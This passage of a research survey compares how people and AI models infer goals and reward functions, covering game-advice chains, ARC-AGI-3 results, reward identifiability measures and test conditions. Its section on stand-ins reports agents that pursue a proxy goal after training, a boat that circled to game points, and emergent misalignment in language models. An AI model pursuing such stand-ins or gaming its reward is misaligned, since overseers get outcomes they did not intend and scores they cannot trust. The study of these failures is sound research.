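| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 |

By the eighth life, a typical chain had got as far as the single agent had after about four. The length limit explains only part of the loss, since the designers fitted all the rules into the same space. The larger problem for the strongest models was that each writer had seen only the previous note and one life, so rules that took several lives to work out could be missing from the notes. On the ten worlds where each model lost most, letting the writer read the full record of earlier lives recovered 82 percent of the loss for GPT-6 Astra and 70 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol.

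Errors often carried over from one note to the next. GPT-6.1 Sol repeated a wrong statement in the next note 60 percent of the time and corrected it 16 percent of the time. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 49 and 20 percent. Errors did little damage overall because only 4 to 6 percent of the facts in late notes were wrong. Missing facts were a much bigger problem because late notes contained only about half of the rules.

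Tessler and colleagues found almost no loss when people passed on knowledge, but differences between the experiments make it hard to conclude that people do this better than models. Liu changed the layout and starting conditions after every life, so a note could not simply describe a route, and many of Liu's worlds take more than one life to understand. Each person in the human chains also had two lives. Revising an inherited message does not seem to explain the difference in results. When Liu asked GPT-6.1 Sol to revise the previous note instead of writing a new one, its average on the ten hardest worlds for chains rose only from 1.65 to 1.98. Liu's worlds have a graphical version that people could play, but nobody has yet tested people on it.

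### Learning the reward or learning the rules

A player who finishes a game in fewer lives may have learned what counts as winning, how the squares behave, or both. Most of the effects on exploration that Colas and colleagues measured concern how the game works. Players already know that dying costs a life, so they learn a fact about yellow from "yellow kills you" but little about the reward. The same is true of advice about making tools. But "get rid of all the green squares" is about the reward, because a player could know what every collision does and still not know which squares to remove.

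The researchers found that 88 percent of human messages described how the game works, 74 percent how to lose and 64 percent how to win. The benefit of detailed win conditions is the study's best evidence that advice helped people and models learn the reward, but it is only a correlation. Writers who explained how to win may also have explained everything else better. Players also had clues to the reward from the instructions, which listed possible ways to win, such as removing all squares of certain colours, and from the score on the screen.

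Tessler and colleagues used GPT-3, an early language model, to sort nearly 4,000 sentences. Most mentioned neither winning nor losing, and those that did were more often about losing. Concrete facts about the game and concrete instructions predicted the next player's performance about equally well, while general strategies had a smaller effect. Message length made no difference once the researchers accounted for content, which suggests that the longer messages in the later study helped because they contained more facts. The analysis had no separate category for statements about winning and losing, so it cannot show how much they contributed.

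Liu comes closer to separating the two by checking each note against a list of facts. Of the 323 facts in all the worlds, 65 concern the goal and 64 concern dangers, while the rest cover mechanisms, the order of actions, quantities and exceptions. The notes of the two strongest models failed mainly in crafting worlds and in worlds of machines with dials and lamps. In the machine worlds, each kind of fact appeared in the notes at rates between 4 and 27 percent, compared with 37 to 69 percent elsewhere. Goals were not especially hard to write down.

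Nobody has yet given one group of players only the goal and another only the mechanics. VGDL would make this easy because the win condition is a separate part of the program. An experimenter could keep every collision rule in beesAndBirds the same and change only which colour the player has to remove. Players who had read advice about the old version would know the mechanics but be wrong about the goal, and the number of lives they needed to notice the change would measure reward learning alone.

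## How do people and models compare when nobody states the goal?

Someone who learns a game from instructions may also have worked out part of it by playing. To find out what the words contributed, an experimenter needs a control condition in which similar learners play the same games without them:

benefit of instructions = score with instructions − score without.

Suppose two learners both score 80 with instructions, but without them one scores 70 and the other 20. The instructions add 10 points to the first learner's score and 60 to the second's, which testing only with instructions would not show. Colas and colleagues included a condition without instructions in their video games. The robot game had no such condition for people, so nobody knows how much of their score came from the messages and how much from the running score on the screen.

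### Puzzle games without a stated goal

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games, all without instructions, that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Anyone can play 25 of them. The foundation keeps 55 for testing commercial models and another 55 for its yearly competition.

Each game uses a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. The prompt begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." Players know which actions are available, but they must discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. When they reach the winning state, the next level begins. The public games have six to ten levels each.

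The ARC-AGI-3 designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go", so that players could not guess the goal from what they know of the world. They also guarded against accidental wins, which Shah and colleagues had criticised in Atari games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that programs acting at random for a million steps had to fail to beat any level after the opening tutorial.

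To set the human baseline, the foundation had 486 members of the public try 414 candidate games in 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. Participants had one attempt at each game and received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. The foundation kept a game only if at least two people, out of about ten, finished every level.

Even so, people finished only 145 of 342 attempts (42 percent) in the records ARC Prize published for the 25 public games, which are easier than the others.

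In some games, the hard part was getting started. Of the ten people who tried ka59, three finished all seven levels and two completed at least five levels, but the other five people completed one level or none. In bp35, at least ten of 14 people completed six or more of the nine levels, but only two finished. People seem to have failed ka59 mostly because they never understood it, and bp35 mostly because the last levels were hard.

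### From below 1 percent to 100 percent

Of the four leading models tested at launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest on RHAE, the foundation's measure of action efficiency, with 0.5 percent. The other three scored between 0.1 and 0.4 percent. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that two later models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, also scored below 1 percent.

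Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.8 percent on July 9, 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2 percent on July 24. Opus 5 also finished five public games that no model had beaten, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9 percent, though in a different set-up. The table gives each model's score in the foundation's standard set-up and its best score in any set-up. The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

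| Model | Released or listed | Standard set-up (%) | Best score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3 | 100 |

Fable 5.2 leads in the standard set-up, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads when each model runs in the set-up that suits it best. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including its own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6's 7.8 percent without mentioning that the set-ups differed. In the standard set-up, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a very large gain for two months.

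### What remembering between moves contributed

The two set-ups differ in what a model can remember. This mattered a lot for GPT-5.6 Sol because, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains, the standard set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes in its replies, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn.

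The standard set-up also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the limit allows about 42 screens. People need about 50 actions for one of the longer levels, so by the end of such a level the model could no longer see its first screens.

OpenAI changed both settings by keeping the model's reasoning from one move to the next and replacing the cut-off with compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent while the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester would score 48 percent on these games, so as late as July a leading model with both changes still did worse than the average tester.

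ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games with both the standard set-up and OpenAI's settings, at six levels of reasoning effort. Scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent with the standard set-up and from 96.7 to 99.9 percent with OpenAI's settings, where reasoning effort made little difference. With reasoning effort set to "none", the score rose from 35.2 to 96.7 percent. There should be little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so much of the gain probably came from the better handling of the game's history. ARC Prize tested the two changes only together, so this can't be confirmed.

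ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. It keeps the standard set-up because that set-up treats every company's model alike, and because the organisation believes a generally intelligent system should manage with the notes it chooses to write down. But a person at the test centre could remember why they had made their last move, so the set-up that preserves the model's reasoning seems more natural for a comparison with people.

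GPT-6 Astra's average reduction of 51.7 percent in actions per level, mentioned earlier, came from that set-up at maximum effort. There, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0 percent of levels. The foundation found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. The foundation had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even in games they could finish.

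Part of Astra's lead may come from the incentives. The foundation paid people for finishing games, not for using few actions, and limited them to 20 to 30 minutes per game. They lost little by trying a key to see what happened, whereas a model can think for a long time before each move. That thinking was expensive, and the 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, compared with about $13 per attempted game for a person, before bonuses.

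In its notes, Astra recorded rules, coordinates and unfinished plans in a shorthand it invented for each game, such as "extend8 to3" for lengthening a mechanism of colour 8. In a separate test, it could also write and run programs. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and moving patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened on the screen. People had no such tools, so the foundation treats that test as a measure of the model and its software together.

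### Smaller systems that test hypotheses

Systems built around weaker models can also do well if their designers make them test their ideas systematically. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry in the foundation's competition that scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard. It used an open model, compressed to run on a single graphics card for nine hours without internet access. The system tests a hypothesis about the rules with a few actions, then records in files which rules it has confirmed or ruled out. Frieder attributes the result to many design choices rather than any single one. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the competition with a score of 72.56 percent.

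Retrodict, an agent on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, must show that a proposed rule fits everything it has already seen before it uses an action to test the rule. Colas and colleagues' model similarly replays its own moves under each candidate rule set. Retrodict scored 99.9 percent for $654, but this was on the public games, which its designer could study beforehand.

The foundation has evidence that such preparation can greatly affect scores. Before launch, researchers at Duke University used three of the public games to build software around Opus 4.6. The software raised the model's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of another public game, tr87, but the score stayed at 0 on bp35.

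If one of the strongest models already scores 99.9 percent in the no-instruction control, advice from a teacher can't raise its score noticeably. An experimenter could still count how many actions the advice saves, or choose games in which trial and error is too slow or too risky to reveal the goal.

### The Game of Hidden Rules

ARC-AGI-3 games differ in so many ways at once that it is difficult to tell what makes one harder than another. *The Game of Hidden Rules* (Pulick, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) introduced a game in which experimenters can change one feature of the task at a time. The board has 36 cells and a bucket at each corner. The player knows that the aim is to clear the board by dragging pieces of various shapes and colours into the buckets, but not which moves the hidden rule allows. A piece disappears if the move is allowed and returns to its cell if it is not.

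*Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules* (Pulick, Menkov and colleagues, 2023) tested people and two reinforcement learning algorithms. The algorithms received 0 for an accepted move and −1 for a rejected one, so the hidden rule was also the reward function. One algorithm, DQN, estimates how much reward each move will lead to, and the other, REINFORCE, adjusts its policy directly.

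The researchers started with four rules. Under each of them, a random move has a one in four chance of being right.

| Rule | Moves it allows | Difficulty for the algorithms | Effect of loosening the rule on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrant | Each piece goes into the bucket nearest its quarter of the board | Easiest | No clear difference |
| Alternating | Bottom-left bucket, then top-right, and so on | Second easiest | Harder |
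| Clockwise | Top-left bucket first, then the next one clockwise each time | Second hardest | Harder |
| Shape | Each of the four shapes has its own bucket | Hardest | No clear difference |

About 25 people recruited online played each rule, for three to seven boards. The researchers counted how many moves each person made before starting a run of ten correct ones, which a random player achieves about once in a million tries. The algorithms started with random network weights and played each rule in 50 runs, each lasting 4,000 boards for DQN and 60,000 for REINFORCE. The researchers measured the algorithms' total number of mistakes. Because the measures differ, the study compares which rules were hard for each kind of learner rather than how fast people and algorithms learned.

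People found the four rules about equally hard. The only significant difference was that the alternating rule took longer than the quadrant rule, although with so few people the study could have missed others. For the algorithms, every difference between rules was significant. A sequence of four buckets was harder than a sequence of two, as expected. The researchers were surprised that the shape rule was hard, and traced the difficulty to how they had encoded the board. The networks received separate inputs for each cell, with no indication that a star in one corner was the same kind of thing as a star in another, which a person sees immediately.

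Pulick and colleagues then loosened the rules to allow more moves. In one version of the clockwise rule, every second piece could go into any bucket. All six looser rules were easier for both algorithms, but the three looser sequence rules were harder for people, even though these rules make ten correct moves in a row by luck much more likely. When every second move is free, a random player's chance of such a run rises from about one in a million to about one in a thousand.

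The researchers' explanation is that people reason from their mistakes. Under the strict clockwise rule, a random player gets an average of three rejections for every accepted move, and each rejection rules out some possible patterns. When every second move is free, the average falls to 1.5, and an accepted free move fits almost any pattern the player has in mind. The algorithms mainly reinforce accepted moves, so they benefit when more moves are accepted. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it.

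We can't learn much about current models from either algorithm, because both started without any knowledge, whereas a language model has already been trained on text about clockwise order and shapes. The result for people is more lasting, because it shows that a more permissive goal can be harder to infer from trial and error.

### Discovering a goal and understanding a person

In both tests, the designers fix the goal in advance, and players can reliably see when they have succeeded. A player with the wrong idea of how to win an ARC-AGI-3 level will notice that the level does not end. ARC Prize points out that its games have predictable mechanics and closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world. Players also don't have to interpret what another person means. The customer who asks for "the JetBlue flight", by contrast, has left something unsaid, and the assistant gets no on-screen confirmation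 that it has guessed correctly.

An ARC-AGI-3 score also combines discovering the goal with learning the controls, working out how objects behave and carrying out a plan, because the foundation counts all the actions together. It estimates the fewest actions that someone who already understands a game would need, and attributes the extra actions in the best first-time play to exploration. But a player may use those extra actions to find out either what a key does or what the goal is.

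The scoring gives little weight to speed at the stage where a player probably learns most about the goal. In a six-level game, the tutorial level counts for 1/21 of the score (just under 5 percent). A player who takes a long time to discover the goal there and then plays well loses little, while one who never discovers it scores zero. The Game of Hidden Rules avoids most of this mixture, since players know from the start how to move a piece and that they have to clear the board. They have to infer which moves are allowed on the way.

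## Does a high score show that the right reward function was found?

A player who finishes every level of an ARC-AGI-3 game has found a goal that works on those levels, but it may not be the one the designers had in mind. If the winning state were always at the right-hand edge of the screen, a player who thought the aim was to reach that edge would score as well as one who knew the real rule. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine it. Ng and Russell pointed out that reward functions are often not identifiable, because several of them fit the same behaviour.

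### Differences that never show in play

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) catalogued the changes to a reward function that leave each kind of evidence unchanged. The simplest is rescaling, such as doubling every weight, which doesn't affect any choices.

Adding the same amount to the value of every option also leaves one-off choices unchanged. Every flight in Lin and colleagues' game belongs to one of four airlines, so a customer with a weight of 1 for JetBlue and 0 for the other three makes the same choices as one with 0.5 for JetBlue and −0.5 for the others. The second set of weights makes every flight worth 0.5 less. The experimenters could have drawn either customer, and no one could tell which from the bookings. In the robot game, the learner may collect one object or five, so adding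 5 points to every object would change its choices by turning many bad objects into good ones.

Tasks with several steps allow a subtler change, potential-based shaping. It gives each situation a number Φ, called its potential, then pays the learner for moving to a higher potential and charges it for moving to a lower one:

R′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Here *s* is the situation before action *a*, *s*′ is the situation after it, and γ is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Suppose γ is 1 and a robot earns 10 points for carrying a cup from the hall, through a corridor, to the kitchen. Give the corridor a potential of 4 and both rooms a potential of 0. Entering the corridor now earns 4 points and going on to the kitchen earns 10 − 4 = 6, so the total is still 10. Turning back loses the 4 points, so the robot gains nothing by walking back and forth,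 unlike the boat in CoastRunners that circled for points. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping never changes which policies are best. Someone watching the robot therefore can't tell whether it is rewarded for entering the corridor.

The last kind of difference that a score can't detect involves situations or features that the evidence doesn't cover. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, for a broad class of environments, that behaviour determines the reward only up to shaping and changes in situations that the behaviour never reaches. A testbed has a similar problem with features that never vary. If every flight in the test is non-stop, a learner can get a perfect score with any weight on the number of stops. Rescaling and shaping don't affect which policy is best, but a wrong weight on stops can lead to bad choices once the customer is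 offered a flight with a stop.

### Two estimates of the same weights

Suppose the true weights of two properties are 1 and 0.5. Learner A estimates them as 2 and 1, and learner B as 0.5 and 1. Their straight-line distances from the truth are

A: √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.12  B: √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71.

B's weights are closer to the true weights, but B makes worse choices, like the closer learner in the mushroom example. Offered an option with only the first property, (1, 0), and one with only the second, (0, 1), A values them at 2 and 1 and correctly takes the first. B values them at 0.5 and 1 and takes the second. Weight distance does not reflect that B has the two properties in the wrong order of importance.

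Choice accuracy scores A correctly, but it also misses some errors. It can't detect A's doubling, which matters when the learner has to weigh the reward against something outside it. Swapping the second option for the first is worth 0.5, but an assistant that believed A's estimate would give up as much as 1 for the swap. Choice accuracy can also miss B's error entirely, because B always chooses correctly if every test pair contains one option that is better on both properties.

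A person who makes mistakes can reveal more about their reward function than one who never does. Skalse and colleagues show this for a common model in which people err more often when two options are close in value. With an inverse temperature β of 1, someone with the true weights would pick the better option above 62 percent of the time, and someone with A's weights would pick it 73 percent of the time. Enough repeated choices would then show that A's weights are twice the true ones. This works only if the observer already knows β, because A's weights with a β of 0.5 also give 62 percent.

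### Comparing reward functions directly

EPIC, the distance that *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* introduced, ignores rescaling and shaping. A researcher calculates it in three steps:

1. Convert both reward functions to a standard form that is the same for all versions that differ only by shaping. In one-off choices, this just means subtracting the average reward.
2. Choose a collection of situations and actions, and calculate the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards across it.
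3. Calculate the distance, √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The result is 0 for equivalent reward functions, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. The table shows this result for A and B, along with their accuracy at choosing between pairs of options. These figures hold if both properties have the same spread and, in the middle row, follow independent bell curves.

| Options in the test | A's accuracy (%) | A's EPIC distance | B's accuracy (%) | B's EPIC distance |
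|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both properties rise together | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| The properties vary independently | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0.32 |
| One rises as the other falls | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

EPIC ranks A and B correctly, unlike weight distance. But B's result can range from perfect to the worst possible, depending on which options the researcher samples.

The inventors of EPIC demonstrated this weakness with a reward function called Mirage, which matches the true reward in a simulated maze except near one distant spot behind a wall, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. Measured on random movements, Mirage was only 0.017 from the true reward, and on an expert's movements the distance was practically zero. A mixture of the two kinds of movement reached the spot more often and gave a distance of 0.397. Programs trained on Mirage did very badly at the real task, so the largest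 distance was the informative one. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) adds that sampling too widely also causes problems, because a learned reward function gives inaccurate values in situations unlike its training data.

*STARC* also ignores differences in reward that leave the average over an action's outcomes unchanged. If an action has two equally likely outcomes, rewards of 4 and 6 are equivalent to 5 and 5, because only the average affects which policy is best. A STARC distance removes these differences and the effects of shaping from both reward functions, divides each by its overall size, and measures how far apart they are. The averages depend on the environment, so the distance applies to one environment at a time. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for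 EPIC.

In larger environments, researchers have to estimate the distance from samples, which is much less exact. In a simulated reaching task, the estimate for a shaped copy of the true reward was 0.90, though the real distance was 0. The estimate was 1.38 for a random reward function and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true one. These estimates rank the three functions correctly, but anyone who saw only the 0.90 would think the shaped copy was a poor match.

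Researchers also disagree about whether a small distance predicts good results in practice. It did in the maze experiments. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), however, the EPIC distance to a reference reward had almost no correlation with benchmark scores (−0.08 on one set of simulated control tasks and +0.08 on another). That study sampled only situations that a competent policy visits. This narrow sample may partly explain the result, since an expert's movements also failed to expose Mirage.

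People could take the same kind of test if they stated their beliefs, as the learners in *Show or tell?* did. A researcher could then correlate both people's and models' answers with the true values.

### When a stand-in passes the test

Reinforcement learning agents can learn to pursue something else even when they receive the true reward during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids hazards to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the hazards and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin. In this kind of failure, called goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the real one only in training.

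*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. During training, it had a partner that knew the order and led the way. The researchers then replaced that partner with one that always took a wrong order. The agent followed the new partner and kept losing points, although it could see the losses. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. That was a failure of skill, and it did less harm because an inactive agent doesn't lose points.

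In each of these experiments, the researchers built a test level in which the goal and the stand-in call for different actions.

| Goal | Stand-in | Level that separates them | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Go to the right-hand end | The coin is somewhere else | Langosco and colleagues |
| Reach the cheese in a maze | Go to the upper right corner | The cheese is somewhere else | Langosco and colleagues |
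| Open chests, using up one key each | Collect keys | There are more keys than chests | Langosco and colleagues |
| Reach the yellow line | Reach anything yellow | A red line and a yellow gem | Langosco and colleagues |
| Visit spheres in the right order | Follow the partner | The partner takes a wrong order | Shah and colleagues |

The yellow line is a special case because nothing in training showed whether colour or shape mattered. The agent chose the yellow gem 89 percent of the time, which is a mistake only if the designers meant it to look for lines.

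More varied training often helps. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels made the CoinRun agent much more likely to pursue it. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent learned to pursue the coin by continuing to train on the changed levels, without any information about the reward in those levels.

An agent can learn a stand-in for the intended goal even when its training data rule that stand-in out. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earned points for apples and lost them when monsters caught it. Shields gave protection but no points. Training rounds lasted only 25 steps, and monsters were almost always around. In longer rounds, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and collected fewer apples as a result. The rewards it had received in training were enough to distinguish the two goals, but confusing them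 had lowered its score only a little. Identifiability concerns what an ideal learner could infer from the data, and an actual learner may infer less.

An agent may not have learned a single goal. The CoinRun agent had one component that chose actions and another that estimated how promising each situation was. The second component gave its highest estimates beside the wall at the end of the level, but when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

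These agents are several years old and far simpler than current language models. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) treats goal misgeneralisation as related to a newer problem, in which further training on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, makes a language model misbehave much more widely. Liu and colleagues used a similar kind of test, pairing robot videos with slightly altered instructions, and current models still have trouble with it.

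### Preferences or mistakes?

So far, whoever was acting chose well or made only random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person's behaviour π as the result of a reward function R and a planner *p*, the procedure that turns preferences into actions, mistakes included:

π = *p*(R).

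An observer sees only the policy π. A customer who always books the most expensive flight may like high prices and choose well, like low prices and choose as badly as possible, or have no preference and book out of habit. More observations can't distinguish these explanations, because all three predict the same booking every time. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

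Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not pick out the right reward function. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Reversing both takes very little extra code, so "likes high prices and chooses well" is about as simple as "likes low prices and chooses badly". They also argue that a realistic account of a person, with the usual biases, is more complicated than the absurd explanations. This second argument is less rigorous and relies on evidence such as how much people disagree about which decisions are irrational.

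Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that, to infer a person's reward function, an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want or how well they choose, and that these cannot come from observation alone. People evidently share many such assumptions, since they often agree about one another's mistakes.

The teacher models in this field also allow different reward functions to explain the same remarks equally well. In the mushroom study, the probability of a remark depends on β times U, where U is the remark's usefulness to a literal learner. Reversing the sign of every feature weight reverses the sign of U, and reversing the sign of β as well restores the original probabilities. The model therefore assigns the same probabilities to the remarks of a competent guide who likes green mushrooms and a guide who dislikes them and always gives the worst advice for that taste.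 Sumers and colleagues exclude the second guide by assuming that β is positive, an uncontroversial assumption that does not come from the data.

### What words settle and what they leave open

Words are very good at ruling out stand-ins for the intended goal. "Get the coin" distinguishes the coin from the end of the level without any extra levels, and the agent in the maze can learn from "find the line" that shape matters. Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two kinds of evidence leaves less ambiguity than using either alone, provided that neither already contains all the relevant information in the other. Remarks and choices complement each other in this way, as they did in the flight game.

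Most remarks still leave much of the reward function unspecified. "Yellow is bad" gives the direction of a preference but not its strength, and "Stay away" doesn't even identify the feature. In tests by Hwang and colleagues, GPT-4o found all the measurements that mattered to the robot's task when the instructions were clear, and 91 percent of them when the instructions were ambiguous. Clarifying the ambiguous instructions first made its selection more precise but reduced the share it found to 88 percent.

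Examples can also outweigh an explicit instruction. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, an early language model, ten worked dialogues about expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3. In each dialogue, the model asked for the two unknown values and then gave the answer. The prompt also told it to answer once it knew the values of all the variables. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher replied, "What's 6?" It had learned to ask at least one question before answering. Current models would probably not make this mistake, but a test in which the instruction and the examples always agree can't show which one a model is following.

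A learner can reduce the ambiguity by asking for more information. In Merker, Walker and Bobu's *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot compares several demonstrations of a task. It treats a feature as well understood if the person handles it consistently, and as uncertain if the person's handling of it varies widely. The robot then says which features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that address them. This recovered the reward significantly better than asking for demonstrations at random.

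Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies to all of this, because speaking is also a kind of behaviour. "I like cheap flights" is evidence that the speaker likes cheap flights only if they are sincere and know what they like. The greatest advantage of language over silent observation may be that these assumptions are usually safe, and much easier to accept than a detailed theory of how someone makes mistakes when booking flights.

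### Does anything matter besides behaviour?

An engineer might reply that a robot that always does the right thing is good enough, whatever its reward function, and Skalse and colleagues partly agree. In their framework, ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the evidence leads to the same result in the intended use. Most kinds of evidence meet this condition when a robot will act in the environment where it learned. By the same reasoning, Abbeel and Ng's apprentice could copy an expert without knowing the expert's weights.

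A learner with the wrong reward function can behave perfectly in one environment and fail when the environment changes. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learner who has inferred that the user prefers A to C and C to B. Both choose A when it is available, but without it the learner goes to C, the user's last choice. The paper also describes two reward functions for a small grid that recommend the same route past a cliff when every step goes as planned. If the floor is slippery, only one of them favours a safer route. The EPIC distance between these reward functions is 0.27, but a test on a dry floor would find no difference.

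Skalse and colleagues prove that if some actions have different effects in a new environment, a learner's reward function can fit the original evidence perfectly and still assign any values at all to those actions. The proof requires rewards that depend on an action's outcome as well as the action itself. Most language testbeds are less exposed to this problem because they use a short list of features whose weights stay the same on every level.

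In such a testbed, the designer can look for the remaining errors directly. After training, a program can list the sets of weights that still fit everything the learner has seen and heard, then pick test options that those sets rank differently. For learners A and B, these would be pairs in which one option has more of one property and less of the other. A high score on those pairs would rule out B's weights, but not a stand-in reward function that depends on a feature the designer did not list, such as where on the screen the better option appears.

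## Do people and models take the same test?

Even a test that separates the right reward function from a stand-in compares people and models poorly if they take it under different conditions. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much conditions can matter, using two-option questions about pictures. People got 66.9 percent right when they saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, and 81.0 percent when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Thirteen of the 20 models beat the lower human score, but only six beat the higher one.

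Researchers seldom publish these details. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduced such benchmarks and found that 52 gave no human score and only one mentioned a time limit. Reports on reward-inference testbeds usually give more detail, and they show that people and models often worked under different conditions.

| Testbed | What people received | What models received | Who set the human baseline |
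|---|---|---|---|
| Robot game | Messages, running score, practice level, eight seconds per level | Messages, a list of nine features, word lists or training examples | 104 online pairs, including inattentive ones |
| Flight game with remarks | Remarks and the result of each booking | Remarks, plus training on 722 other games | Nobody on the same test |
| Flight game without remarks | Flights and choices as text, a questionnaire after each round | The same text; some models also had 6,240 training conversations | 720 online workers, serving 48 of the 624 users |
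| Video games with advice | Moving picture, tutorial, hints about ways to win | Exact object positions, a list of all possible kinds of rule | 120 of 122 online participants |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Prompt, list of actions, coloured screen, one attempt | The same prompt and actions, the screen as a grid of cells | Members of the public who completed the level |

### Information and input

The robot game gave people an advantage by showing them a running score that the models did not receive. An experimenter can remove this advantage by hiding the score or by giving it to the models too.

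In the video games, the model had more information than people did. Colas and colleagues told people a few possible ways to win. Their model started with every type of object, collision and winning condition that its game language could express, so the true rules were always among its candidates. The instructions could have given people the same list.

The model also received the exact position and colour of each object, while people had to watch the squares move. Qiu and colleagues avoided this difference in the flight game without remarks by giving people and models the same written descriptions. To check whether the wording hurt a model's performance, they gave Gemma 2 9B plain numbers instead, and it did no better.

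The one remaining difference was the questionnaire. People rated the user's preferences after every round, before they saw the next flights. The models answered the same questions in a side branch of the conversation, so they started the next round without those answers in the conversation. The questionnaire may have helped people by making them think, or it may have tired them. The difference probably didn't matter much, since Gemma's recommendations hardly changed when the researchers added its own stated estimates to the conversation. Testing a group of people without the questionnaire would show whether it affected them.

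### Time and motor skill

Time limits and arrow-key controls favour models, because models don't make motor errors. Colas and colleagues made their model wait after each action, which limited it to about five actions a second but didn't limit how long it could compute between them. A run of the model took between an hour and a day, whereas people typically finished five games, including writing advice, in 49 minutes. In avoidGeorge, which requires rapid planning, the median model completed all four levels without advice and the median person completed none. The model's extra time to compute may explain much of that gap.

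Games in which nothing moves until the player acts, such as those in ARC-AGI-3, avoid this problem. In faster games, an experimenter could tell some people all the rules before they start. Any levels they still fail must be hard for some reason other than not knowing the rules. Colas and colleagues ran this check on a model but not on people. Once given the rules, the model solved most games in its first life.

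### Learning after a lifetime of preparation

A score after ten lessons depends on the learner's earlier experience or training. People have years of experience with language and often with video games, while language models have been trained on text. Even the small network in the robot game had been trained on about 14,000 examples, and the flight models that Qiu and colleagues trained had been given 31,200 choices by simulated users before the five rounds of the test.

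Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people's prior knowledge helps them. They built a game in which the player must take a key to a door while avoiding spikes and a pink enemy. The instructions didn't mention the goal. The researchers then changed how things looked but not the rules, the reward or the shortest route, and had 120 new people play each version.

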